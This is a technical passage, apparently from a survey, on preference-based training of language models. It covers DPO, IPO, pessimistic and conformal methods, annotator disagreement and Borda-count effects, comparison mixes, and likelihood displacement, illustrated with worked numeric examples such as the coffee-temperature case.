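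The experiments trained models on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many language models. DPO's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At its best epoch, PEPO reached 76.1% with a Llama model and 87.2% with Mistral 7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two earlier pessimistic methods. Those earlier methods lose their guarantees when the source of the responses is unknown, as it was here. Two or three policies were enough for PEPO, and with the seven-billion-parameter models, using more made the results worse because each policy was then trained on less data. PEPO also doesn't produce a single network that a developer could train further, because it combines the policies each time it generates text.

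Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, estimate uncertainty with conformal prediction, which builds sets of plausible outcomes that contain the true one at a chosen rate. They train a first policy with DPO and measure how often its predictions fail on a separate set of labelled comparisons. They use these results to determine whether one or both outcomes are plausible for a new pair, and convert this into a range of reward gaps. They then train the final policy on new, unlabelled pairs to maximise the expected log-likelihood of the preferences under the worst gap in that range.

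For pairwise choices the result is simple. If only one outcome is plausible, the objective for a reward gap z in its favour is

log σ(z) − εz for z > 0,

where ε is the probability that the range still allows for the other outcome. If ε is below one half, the best gap satisfies σ(z) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the fitted preference stops at 90%, a gap of 2.2, and even unanimous labels can't push it to infinity. If both outcomes are plausible, the best gap is zero.

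The effect of such a cap doesn't fade as a prior's would. If the calibration data leave both outcomes plausible for C and A, the objective favours an even split, even though the annotator picks C 71% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of bias can persist however many unlabelled pairs they add, as long as the calibration set and the chosen error rates stay fixed. The coverage guarantee holds on average over prompts, and it requires that calibration and future cases are exchangeable and that the preference model is correct. Unlike a posterior, it doesn't give the probability that a particular reward gap lies in its range.

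The main experiment used rankings of six responses and an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. At equal target coverage, the final policy's sets of plausible rankings were 2.78% smaller on average than DPO's, and it ordered pairs correctly 66.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for DPO. The experiment's settings correspond to ε = 2/3, a value so large that in the pairwise version a gap of zero would be optimal for every pair and the policy would learn no preferences.

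## When annotators disagree

A prior over policies can express uncertainty about the strengths one annotator assigns to responses. But most preference datasets pool the choices of many people, and training usually ignores who made which choice, so DPO fits a single set of strengths to everybody. The result can be misleading even with unlimited data, because two people who like different kinds of response don't choose the way one person who likes both kinds would.

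### Cold, lukewarm and hot coffee

Dumoulin and colleagues use the example of annotators who compare coffees served at different temperatures to illustrate the problem. In a version with three temperatures, one annotator likes cold coffee and the other likes hot. Both follow the Luce choice rule, and each makes half the choices.

| | Cold | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who likes cold | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
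| Annotator who likes hot | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| One annotator who likes both | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Single-annotator fit to the pooled choices | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

The annotator who likes cold coffee prefers lukewarm to cold 20% of the time, and the one who likes hot coffee prefers it 95% of the time, so lukewarm beats cold in 58% of the pooled comparisons. By symmetry, lukewarm also beats hot in 58%, while cold and hot each win half of their comparisons. A single annotator with strengths of 0.30 for cold, 0.41 for lukewarm and 0.30 for hot would produce exactly these frequencies. The fitted strength of lukewarm is therefore 0.41, although its strength is 0.20 for each real annotator. DPO at β = 1 produces a policy whose probabilities match the fitted strengths if the reference model gives the three drinks equal probability.

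A single annotator who liked both extremes would pick lukewarm over cold only a third of the time, so the developer can use the pooled data to tell this person apart from the two specialists, but not to tell the specialists apart from someone whose favourite is lukewarm. The Bradley-Terry model fits the data perfectly, so the developer gets no warning that the model is wrong.

Dumoulin and colleagues simulated this with a continuous range of coffee temperatures. They assigned the two peaks of their earlier p* to separate annotators, who made 40% and 60% of the choices. A model trained as if there were one annotator produced lukewarm temperatures and missed the regions that either annotator liked. With so many temperatures, this model no longer fitted the choices exactly. It could not reproduce the large regions where the annotators' strong and opposite preferences cancelled out, leaving the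 true choice probabilities close to one half.

They repeated the experiment with sentences. The simulated annotators were two language models, one trained on short sentences and the other on long ones. Both annotators, and the model in training, used the length-corrected Luce rule. In one dataset, a randomly selected annotator judged each pair, and the resulting policy wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator would. In the other, a single annotator, whose p* was an equal mixture of the two models, judged every pair. The resulting policy wrote mostly short and long sentences, as it should. Both experiments used the same language models and training rule, so the difference came from how the preferences were combined.

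### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe more generally what a single reward model learns from a mixed population. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator used, or a passing error of judgement. They prove that standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives the same ranking as the expected win rate IPO uses as its reward.

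The core of the proof is short. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the fitted rewards must satisfy

Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ P(y beats y′)

for every response y, where both sums run over all opponents y′, and y ties with itself. The right-hand side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of responses. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward.

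The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with all pairs equally common, and a reward model that can give any response any value. A small penalty on large rewards guarantees that the loss has a minimum. The theorem determines the order of the rewards but not the gaps between them. For DPO, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same order applies to the ratio π/π_ref, with opponents drawn from the comparison distribution. The policy's most probable response may therefore still be one that the reference model favoured.

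Borda count ignores much of the intensity of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant gives 10 units of utility to the 20% of users with low incomes and annoys the others, lowering their utility by 1 unit. Average utility rises by 1.2 units, but 80% of users prefer an answer without the grant, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out. Borda count gives the same ranking as average utility when the hidden context adds independent noise with the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution to every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone.

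When annotators disagree, a response can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose one of two responses wins 55% of comparisons. If all annotators have the same preferences, that response has the higher reward. But it would also win 55% if 60% of annotators picked it 92% of the time and the other 40% picked it 0.1% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its average reward across annotators would then be 1.3 units lower than the other response's.

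Shirali and colleagues take average reward as the proper target for a single policy. They show that if every set of individual rewards consistent with the choices must give the same combined ranking, the combined reward must be a weighted sum of the individual rewards. They acknowledge that the weights remain a social and political choice. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply such weights when deciding whose preferences to collect directly and whose to predict with an AI simulator.

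In one example, Shirali and colleagues consider three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. Medium summaries nevertheless win 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the posterior for the average reward would produce a medium summary 2% of the time, compared with 36% for DPO.

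Average reward doesn't always favour the extremes, though. In the coffee example, if the rewards are the logarithms of the strengths, lukewarm has the highest average because each annotator finds the other's favourite almost unacceptable. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, the posterior for this average gives lukewarm a probability of 53%, which is higher than under DPO. Whether DPO gives lukewarm too much probability depends on what p* means. If p* describes how often a person wants each drink, averaging the two annotators' distributions gives lukewarm 20%. If the logarithm of p* measures utility, lukewarm is a sensible compromise for a café that must serve everyone without asking.

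Disagreement also makes the result depend on which responses people compare. With one Bradley-Terry annotator and unlimited data, how often each pair is compared doesn't affect the optimum as long as the comparisons link all the responses. Shirali and colleagues constructed a mixed population in which raising one response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also examined 1,519 questions from Pew surveys of American opinion, using estimated rewards for groups of respondents. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

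Under Borda count, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive. In the coffee example, lukewarm has the highest win rate, 0.55, if a drink's comparison with itself counts as a tie. Suppose the person who likes cold coffee always picks cold when it is on offer, and picks lukewarm over hot 80% of the time instead of 95%. The win rates of cold, lukewarm and hot become 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50, so cold now ranks first. This strategy requires some knowledge of how others will choose, because hot would win if this person always picked it over lukewarm. Paid annotators may have little reason to misreport, but users who give feedback on a product they rely on have more.

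### Learning a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that reward models output a distribution for each response instead of a single number. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean m and standard deviation s, and the loss when y₁ beats y₂ is

−log Φ( (m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A wide distribution should indicate that hidden context affects the response. Unlike the variance in a Bayesian reward model, this width need not shrink as data accumulate.

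Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The reward models received no information about which criterion applied. The researchers measured the share of the variation in reward that the responses themselves explained. In the version that uses a normal distribution, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone, but it dropped to 0.53 with both, which showed that the method had detected the mixture.

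Siththaranjan and colleagues also collected pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts. A second version of their method, which spreads probability over a fixed set of reward values, did so for 32% when it used average rewards. The rate fell to 13% when they instead scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. The model's accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The improvement thus came from scoring disputed answers cautiously. The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

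The estimated widths also depend on the assumed form of the distributions. The loss treats the rewards of the two responses as independent draws, although one person judges both. With the three coffees, the model fits the pooled choices only if cold and hot have the same mean and width, and lukewarm's mean exceeds theirs by about 0.19 times the combined spread in the formula. The choices don't determine how large the widths are, so the method might report great disagreement about cold and hot coffee, or very little.

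### Finding the types

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what can be learned about a single pair of responses from anonymous choices, without assuming a particular preference model. Suppose each response wins half the time. The anonymous data would be the same whether everyone chose at random, half the annotators firmly preferred one response and half the other, or nobody had a preference and the interface forced them to pick. The first case calls for averaging, the second for personalisation, and the third for a better question.

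Asking the same person twice separates stable disagreement from random variation. If y is +1 or −1 according to the choice, Saravanan and colleagues show that

stable disagreement = covariance of the same annotator's two answers,

provided that the answers are independent once the annotator's type is fixed. For lukewarm against cold in the coffee example, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 49% of the time, but someone who answers twice changes their answer only 21% of the time. If a single type of annotator had produced the 58% win rate, people would contradict themselves 49% of the time too. An option to abstain separately measures how often people have no preference. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues needed both kinds of extra data to distinguish all three cases.

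Another approach is to show annotators more than two responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) argues that when annotators differ in unrecorded ways, binary comparisons are insufficient and three-way comparisons are necessary. In the coffee example, if asked to pick the best of all three drinks, the single fitted annotator would choose lukewarm 41% of the time. The two real annotators would choose it only 20% of the time, because each has a favourite among the three. Three-way choices therefore rule out the single annotator, even though it fits every pairwise frequency exactly, but they don't by themselves determine how many types of annotator there are.

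If the types are known, Bayes' rule can infer which one an annotator belongs to. Start with a probability of 0.5 for each type in the coffee example, and suppose the annotator picks cold over lukewarm. The likelihood of this choice is 0.79/0.99, or 0.798, for the type that likes cold, and 0.01/0.21, or 0.048, for the type that likes hot. The posterior probability of the first type is

0.5 × 0.798 / (0.5 × 0.798 + 0.5 × 0.048) = 0.94.

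If the same person then picks lukewarm over hot, the probability rises to 0.99. After the first choice alone, averaging the two types' distributions with the posterior weights gives probabilities of 0.75 for cold, 0.20 for lukewarm and 0.05 for hot. A policy that used these probabilities for this person would rarely serve the wrong extreme.

In practice, a developer also has to learn the types. Chidambaram and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, the same kind of algorithm as PMPO, which alternates between two steps. The first computes each annotator's posterior over types under the current policies. The second retrains each type's policy with DPO, giving more weight to pairs from annotators who probably belong to that type. This gives a genuine posterior over annotator types, but the method fits a single policy for each type, so it doesn't capture uncertainty about the policies.

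Differing preferences are much easier to separate when several choices can be linked to the same annotator. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the preferences of two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made which choice, but they had to specify the number of annotator types in advance, and the method failed with sentences. They suggest recording annotator identities, or using traits such as age and location if these predict preferences.

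Shirali and colleagues ask how much annotator information a single policy needs. DPO assumes that the pooled choice probability is σ of the average reward difference. In the coffee example, the average difference between lukewarm and cold is 0.81, but DPO recovers only 0.31 because strong opposite preferences pull the pooled choices towards an even split. Shirali and colleagues approximately correct the DPO loss using the variance of the reward differences, which can be estimated from just two labels per annotator.

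An exact method exists if representatives of every type label every pair. It keeps only the unanimous labels. If Δ_u is the difference in reward between two responses for type u, the odds that all types agree on the first response instead of the second are

Π σ(Δ_u) / Π σ(−Δ_u) = exp(Σ Δ_u),

and the exponent is the average difference multiplied by the number of types. For lukewarm against cold, the two annotators agree on lukewarm 19.2% of the time and on cold 3.8% of the time. These odds of about 5 to 1 are the exponential of 2 × 0.81. The remaining 77% of cases go to waste. Shirali and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable with more than three types. Under their conditions, any loss that trains the policy directly and converges to the right answer must discard every case of disagreement. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average the rewards and relabel the data.

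In a test with Llama 3 8B and three simulated annotator types that preferred different lengths, the unanimous method ordered 71.7% of test pairs according to the average reward, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. However, the unanimous labels came from resampling the three types' choices for each pair until all agreed, and real annotators would have to do far more work to supply such data.

### Disagreement within one person

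Annotators with the same values may choose differently because they hold different beliefs about the language model. Suppose one answer calculates a drug dose and another refers the reader to a pharmacist. Two annotators both value a correct dose at 1, a wrong dose at −4 and the referral at 0.3. Each should choose the calculation only if they think it is more than 86% likely to be correct. An annotator who thinks it is 95% likely to be correct will choose the dose, and one who thinks it is 80% likely will choose the referral. A statistical model of annotator types would represent this difference in belief as a difference in taste. The choices would also become outdated when annotators learned that the language model had improved.

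Annotators may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. If 30% of them can check a fact and always pick the correct answer, while the rest pick a more confident wrong answer 60% of the time, the correct answer wins 58% of comparisons. If only 10% can check, it wins 46%, and collecting more comparisons would only make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise a more basic doubt about whether there is a preference to measure at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion from whatever the question brought to mind. They accept that many comparisons between clearly better and worse responses reflect stable preferences, but they are concerned about value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically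 neutral.

The researchers examined two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, another annotator rated the harm of two similar requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. Across pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Annotators who had passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and personal traits only weakly predicted this inconsistency.

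Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM by cause. They attributed 57% to the absence of any attitude and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. The sample was small and contained only inconsistent ratings, so these percentages don't show how common either problem is among annotations in general. The sorting also depended partly on what the exchange was about. For example, the researchers defined an erratic rating of a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting offers little to have an opinion about.

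Inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than consistent ones. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. But the rating scale might explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent annotators could then favour people with strict views rather than genuine ones. Ratings can also vary a lot without reversing a choice between two responses.

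Repeating questions can't reveal when annotators interpret the instructions differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may answer consistently, and their disagreement would appear stable in the covariance test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend clearer instructions in such cases, because a personalised model would only preserve the misunderstanding.

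### What average preferences can still do

A defender of ordinary preference training can accept much of this. Random answers weaken a preference without reversing it. In the running example, response C beats response A 71% of the time. If 30% of the choices were coin flips, C would still win 65% of the time, and lowering β from 1 to 0.68 would restore the original effect for this pair. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on a weak preference is often reasonable when the preference reflects real considerations that vary with context. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve reward models.

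Some of the evidence for the critics' case also supports this reply. In the experiment with three types of length preference, a standard reward model that ignored the types still ordered 89.6% of test pairs according to the average reward. For about 80% of the Pew questions, no change in the mix of comparisons affected the ranking. Shirali and colleagues note that a shared policy may even be better than a personalised one on questions of fact or safety.

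The reply is weakest when a small average preference hides large individual ones, because a low β magnifies the average preference. For example, if two people each want lukewarm coffee 20% of the time but it wins 58% of its comparisons, a DPO policy with a uniform reference model and β = 0.1 would choose it 92% of the time.

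## How the compared responses shape where probability goes

When annotators disagree, changing which responses they compare can reverse the ranking a developer learns. The mix of comparisons can also matter with a single annotator, if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe that person's choices or if the policy can't represent the best distribution. The mix also affects the probability of responses that nobody judged, and is relevant to why chosen responses often become less probable during training.

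### When the mix does not matter

With unlimited data, DPO minimises a weighted sum, over pairs of responses, of the KL divergence between the annotator's choice probabilities and the policy's. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that each pair's weight is how often annotators compare it. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the policy can represent any distribution, every divergence can reach zero at once, so the weights don't change the optimum. In the running example at β = 1, the optimum is (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) whether C appears in 90% of the comparisons or 1%.

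With limited data, the mix of comparisons still affects precision. A developer can estimate the odds between C and A directly, or infer them from comparisons of C with B and B with A. For the same total number of comparisons, the indirect estimate of the log-odds has about 3.4 times the variance, because it combines the errors of two estimates, each based on half the data. DPO divides the reward gap by β, so a small β magnifies such errors. After 100 direct comparisons, the reward gap between C and A has a standard error of 0.22. At β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the policy's odds by a factor of about nine.

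### Preferences that no set of strengths fits

The Bradley-Terry model requires the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A to sum to zero. In the running example they are −0.41, −0.51 and 0.92. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences depart from the model by squaring this sum and averaging the square over random triples of responses. The result, which they call the triangle-curl, is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry model fits.

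Preferences can fail this test without being cyclic. Suppose the annotator picks C over A only 60% of the time instead of 71%, and chooses between the other pairs as before. C still beats B and B still beats A, but the log-odds now sum to −0.51. No strengths can reproduce all three rates, so DPO has to compromise, and the mix of comparisons determines the compromise. At β = 0.1 the optimum is:

| Comparisons | A | B | C |
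|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any of C with A | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| All three pairs equally common | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Almost all of C with A | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

If the pairs are equally common, the average loss is only 0.0035 above the minimum a predictor could reach by treating each pair separately. A developer watching the loss would hardly notice the difference, but the policy's answers vary considerably because a β of 0.1 multiplies every fitted gap by ten.

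Wills and colleagues distinguish this structural error from error due to limited capacity, which a larger network can reduce, and error due to limited data, which more comparisons can reduce. Neither change removes the structural error. They bound the excess loss from above by a capacity term plus a triangle-curl term. They also prove a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, under further assumptions that keep preferences and scores bounded.

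Contextual preference accuracy connects the loss to behaviour. It is the share of choices in which the preferred response's probability, relative to the other response's, is higher under the policy than under the reference model. The shortfall from the best possible accuracy is at most √(2 × excess loss). An excess loss of 0.0035 therefore allows a shortfall of up to about eight percentage points. The actual shortfall is zero, because all three policies in the table move every pair in the right direction.

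This accuracy is a coarse measure. In the original running example, its best possible value is 65% if all pairs are equally common. The partly trained policy and the DPO optimum at β = 0.1 both reach that value, although the first produces C 20% of the time and the second 98% of the time. Wills and colleagues warn that the measure does not establish that responses have improved.

IPO's optimum depends on the comparison distribution even when the Bradley-Terry model holds, but the effect can be small. At τ = 0.1 in the running example, drawing opponents from the reference model instead of uniformly lowers C's probability from 39% to 38%. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that IPO with a uniform reference model ranks responses correctly under any comparison distribution if the preference between two responses never weakens as they get further apart in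 the ranking. Bradley-Terry preferences always meet this condition.

The choice of which responses to compare can change how IPO ranks them. Suppose response A beats B and C 51% of the time each, and B beats C 99% of the time. If opponents are drawn uniformly from all three, B has a win rate of 66% and A only 51%, so IPO favours B. IPO ranks A first only if C makes up less than about 2% of the opponents. Chen, He and colleagues prove that whenever one response beats every other, some comparison distribution makes IPO rank it first, but no single distribution works for all preferences. A developer would therefore have to know something about the preferences before choosing the pairs, and Chen, He and colleagues suggest estimating them from earlier comparisons.

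### A policy that cannot move freely

DPO can go wrong even when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, if the policy can't represent the posterior. Gopalan and colleagues construct an example with three responses that start out equally probable and have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second, which has the highest reward.

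If annotators almost always compare the first response with the third, DPO chooses θ to match how often the first one wins. This raises the first response and lowers the second, though hardly anyone has compared the two. At β = 1, the results for different mixes are:

| Training | First | Second | Third | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
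| DPO, mostly first against second | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| DPO, mostly second against third | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 1.75 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

RLHF with accurate rewards cannot reduce the average reward, whatever the policy's limitations. The starting policy has a KL divergence of zero, so its penalised objective equals its average reward. The optimum scores at least as high on that objective, and the penalty never raises a score, so the optimum's average reward is at least as high too. DPO has no such guarantee because it minimises prediction errors on the recorded pairs. Better coverage would not fix this, since the reference model in the example already produces all three responses equally often.

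One parameter for three responses is an extreme restriction. Language models have billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so they are still restricted to some degree. To reduce the effects of this restriction, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the reward of every training response and penalises combinations of these numbers that would change the policy RLHF would reach. The extra numbers are meant to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent, so that this part doesn't distort the policy.

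After training on UltraFeedback, a Llama model with eight billion parameters answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 25.4% before training. The theory may not explain this large gain. Gopalan and colleagues point out that there are usually far fewer training pairs than parameters. If the gradients of the training responses are linearly independent, small parameter changes can produce any pattern of rewards on those responses, and the extra numbers must all be zero to satisfy the constraint exactly. The improvement would then come from the softness of the penalty, which lets the extra numbers absorb some of the training signal and so restrains the policy.

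### Responses that nobody compared

The DPO loss depends only on probability ratios between compared responses, so how the probabilities of other responses change depends on how the policy generalises. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, state as a theorem that a gradient step doesn't change the probability of a response that appears in no comparison. This can't be right in general for a language model, because probabilities have to sum to 1.

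Suppose the policy in the running example has a separate score for each response and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Annotators compare only C and A. Each gradient step raises C's score and lowers A's by the same amount, and B's score stays the same. At β = 1, training ends at (0.45, 0.36, 0.19), so B has gained probability even though annotators never judged it. At β = 0.1, B's probability falls to 0.03 with the same comparisons.

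This objection doesn't undermine Pan and colleagues' practical conclusion that if the data contain no examples of the best answers, nothing in the DPO loss specifically favours them. Pessimistic methods such as PEPO avoid responses with little support in the data, but they can't determine whether a response missing from the data would have been better.

### Choosing what to compare

Pan and colleagues also ask whether developers should spend their effort on better chosen responses or on worse rejected ones. They assume that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from separate sources, π_w and π_l. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref (π_w/π_l)^(1/β), as in the earlier analysis of ideal rejected responses. They conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most.

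The formula alone doesn't support this, because it contains only the ratio of the two sources. Suppose the chosen responses in the running example follow (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), with β = 1. If the rejected responses come from the reference model, DPO reproduces the chosen source, and the trained model answers C half the time. Making the rejected responses uniformly distributed reduces C to 19%. Making the chosen responses uniform instead reduces C only to 33%, so the rejected source has the larger effect in this case.

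Their argument that rejected responses matter less is narrower. Two sources of rejected responses can differ greatly in text that the chosen source rarely produces, but DPO suppresses that text either way. In their experiments, performance changed little when they varied only the rejected responses, but it improved consistently when they improved the chosen ones. It also improved when they raised the quality of both while keeping the gap between them constant. Pairing the best and worst of several candidates may therefore help mainly because the best one is better than a random candidate.

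They also find that when the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones, training essentially amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. When the policy equals the reference model, every pair has the same weight in the gradient. With equal weights, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over rejected responses drawn from the policy, because the probabilities sum to 1, so only the push towards the chosen responses remains. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the weights begin to vary and the match with supervised fine-tuning becomes less exact.

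A developer with a limited labelling budget also has to decide which pairs annotators should see. The information that one comparison provides about a reward gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. A comparison that goes one way 60% of the time gives about 24 times as much information about its gap as one that goes the same way 99% of the time. But if every pair is close, annotators may never compare good answers with the bad ones that the policy sometimes produces.

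The trained policy will also produce different text than the reference model does. In the running example, C makes up 98% of the output after training at β = 0.1, but only 18% of pairs contain C and another response if both responses come from the reference model. Drawing new pairs from the trained policy would concentrate the labels on the responses users will see.

### Repeated rounds

When each round draws its response pairs from the newest policy, its comparisons depend on the previous round's result. Chen, He and colleagues study this feedback for IPO using two mixing coefficients. The coefficient α sets how closely the reference model follows the current policy, from 0, where the reference stays fixed, to 1, where the current policy replaces it after each round. The coefficient λ is the share of compared responses that come from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source.

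Consider first the case in which all compared responses come from the fixed source, so that each response has a constant win rate w. For α below 1, the policy stops changing when, up to a constant,

log π(y) = α log π(y) + (1 − α) log π_ref(y) + w(y)/τ.

Solving for the policy gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( w(y) / ((1 − α)τ) ).

Partial replacement of the reference model therefore multiplies the evidence by 1/(1 − α). In the running example with τ = 1 and uniform opponents, one round gives (0.57, 0.31, 0.12). Repeated rounds with α = 0.9 converge to (0.26, 0.35, 0.39), the same policy as one round at τ = 0.1. With full replacement, the evidence accumulates without limit, as in repeated updating, and all the probability eventually goes to C.

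Chen, He and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, comparing more of the better responses widens the gaps that IPO learns between them. A trained policy produces more of the better responses, so when responses are sampled from the current policy, each round of training can strengthen this effect in the next. If preferences follow a consistent ranking and are stronger between responses further apart in it, the policy comes arbitrarily close to always giving a single answer as λ/((1 − α)τ) grows. They argue that a more diverse reference model does not fundamentally prevent this.

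Cyclic preferences cause a different problem because they can make the policy oscillate. Suppose each of three responses beats the next 60% of the time, as in noisy rock, paper, scissors. If the policy favours rock, paper wins more often in the next round, and once the policy favours paper, scissors wins more often. If all compared responses come from the current policy and the reference model stays fixed, the policy keeps oscillating when τ is below about 0.058. With α = 0.9 this threshold rises to 0.13, and with full replacement the policy oscillates at every τ. Mixing in pairs from a fixed source makes oscillation less likely.

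One test of these predictions used the HelpSteer ratings, which cover at least four responses to most prompts. The ratings were converted into choice probabilities for sets of four responses, and the update formula was applied 3,000 times to each set. Of the 5,042 sets that remained after filtering, 118 had cyclic preferences. A larger α, λ or 1/τ increased the average oscillation in the cyclic sets and moved probability in the other sets towards a single response.

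The experiment did not train a language model, so it is stronger evidence that the formula holds on realistic ratings than of what a training run would do. The cycles may also come from the method, because the researchers picked one rated attribute at random for each pair, so helpfulness might decide one comparison and correctness the next. Chen, He and colleagues cite several studies in which training on newly generated responses outperformed training on a fixed dataset, while Pan and colleagues cite reports that relying too heavily on such responses makes training unstable.

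### When chosen responses become less probable

Researchers call a fall in the probability of chosen responses likelihood displacement. It sounds like a malfunction, but the correct posterior can require it. Dividing the posterior over responses by the reference model gives

π*(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Σ π_ref(y′) exp(r(y′)/β).

The numerator is the weight of the evidence for y, and the denominator is the average weight over responses from the reference model. A response gains probability only if its weight exceeds this average, so having more weight than one particular alternative is not enough.

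In the running example, B beats A 60% of the time. At β = 0.5, the weights of A, B and C are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.25, and their average under the reference model is 0.076. B's weight is above this average, so its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.36. At β = 0.1, B's probability falls to 0.02 because C is better, and C's weight is so large that the average is 17 times B's weight. B ends below its starting probability when β is less than about 0.30. Even at β = 0.1, B's odds against A improve from 1:2 to 29:1, so DPO has learned the preference between A and B correctly.

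A more general result applies when the chosen responses have the same distribution as the reference model's own output. This is roughly the case when developers first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses. The average change in their log-probability is then

Σ π_ref(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −KL(π_ref, π),

which is never positive. Any change to the policy, good or bad, must lower the average log-probability of new responses from this distribution. In the running example the average falls by 0.05 at β = 1 and by 4.7 at β = 0.1. Training can still raise the probability of the particular chosen responses in the dataset, but only by making other responses from the same distribution less probable.

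If annotators instead choose between two different responses from the reference model, the chosen ones start out better than average. Their log-probability then rises by 0.13 on average at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it falls by 3.0 on average, while the log-probability of the rejected responses falls by 4.6.

The same pattern can appear when training has gone badly wrong. Suppose someone asks whether a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. The reference model gives a 20-word warning 40% of the time, a 30-word warning 40% of the time, and a five-word answer saying the mushroom is safe the remaining 20%. Annotators compare only the two warnings and pick the shorter one 73% of the time. Training can adjust only how strongly the policy favours short answers, using a score that changes in proportion to length.

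At β = 1, the DPO loss reaches its minimum when the short warning has a probability of 0.28, the long one 0.10, and the false answer 0.62. Training has matched the preference exactly, but most of the probability has moved to the false answer, which has the opposite meaning and wasn't part of the comparison. The two warnings are alike in almost everything that matters, so the policy can learn only about length from comparing them.

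A real network has many more ways to distinguish the answers, but its responses also share parameters. Gopalan and colleagues cite a line of work, including *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, as showing that a single gradient step can lower the probability of preferred responses. Won and colleagues group that paper with explanations based on the similarity of the two responses in a pair. In Gopalan and colleagues' own example, the best response loses probability at the exact minimum of the loss, so the drop can happen without poor optimisation.

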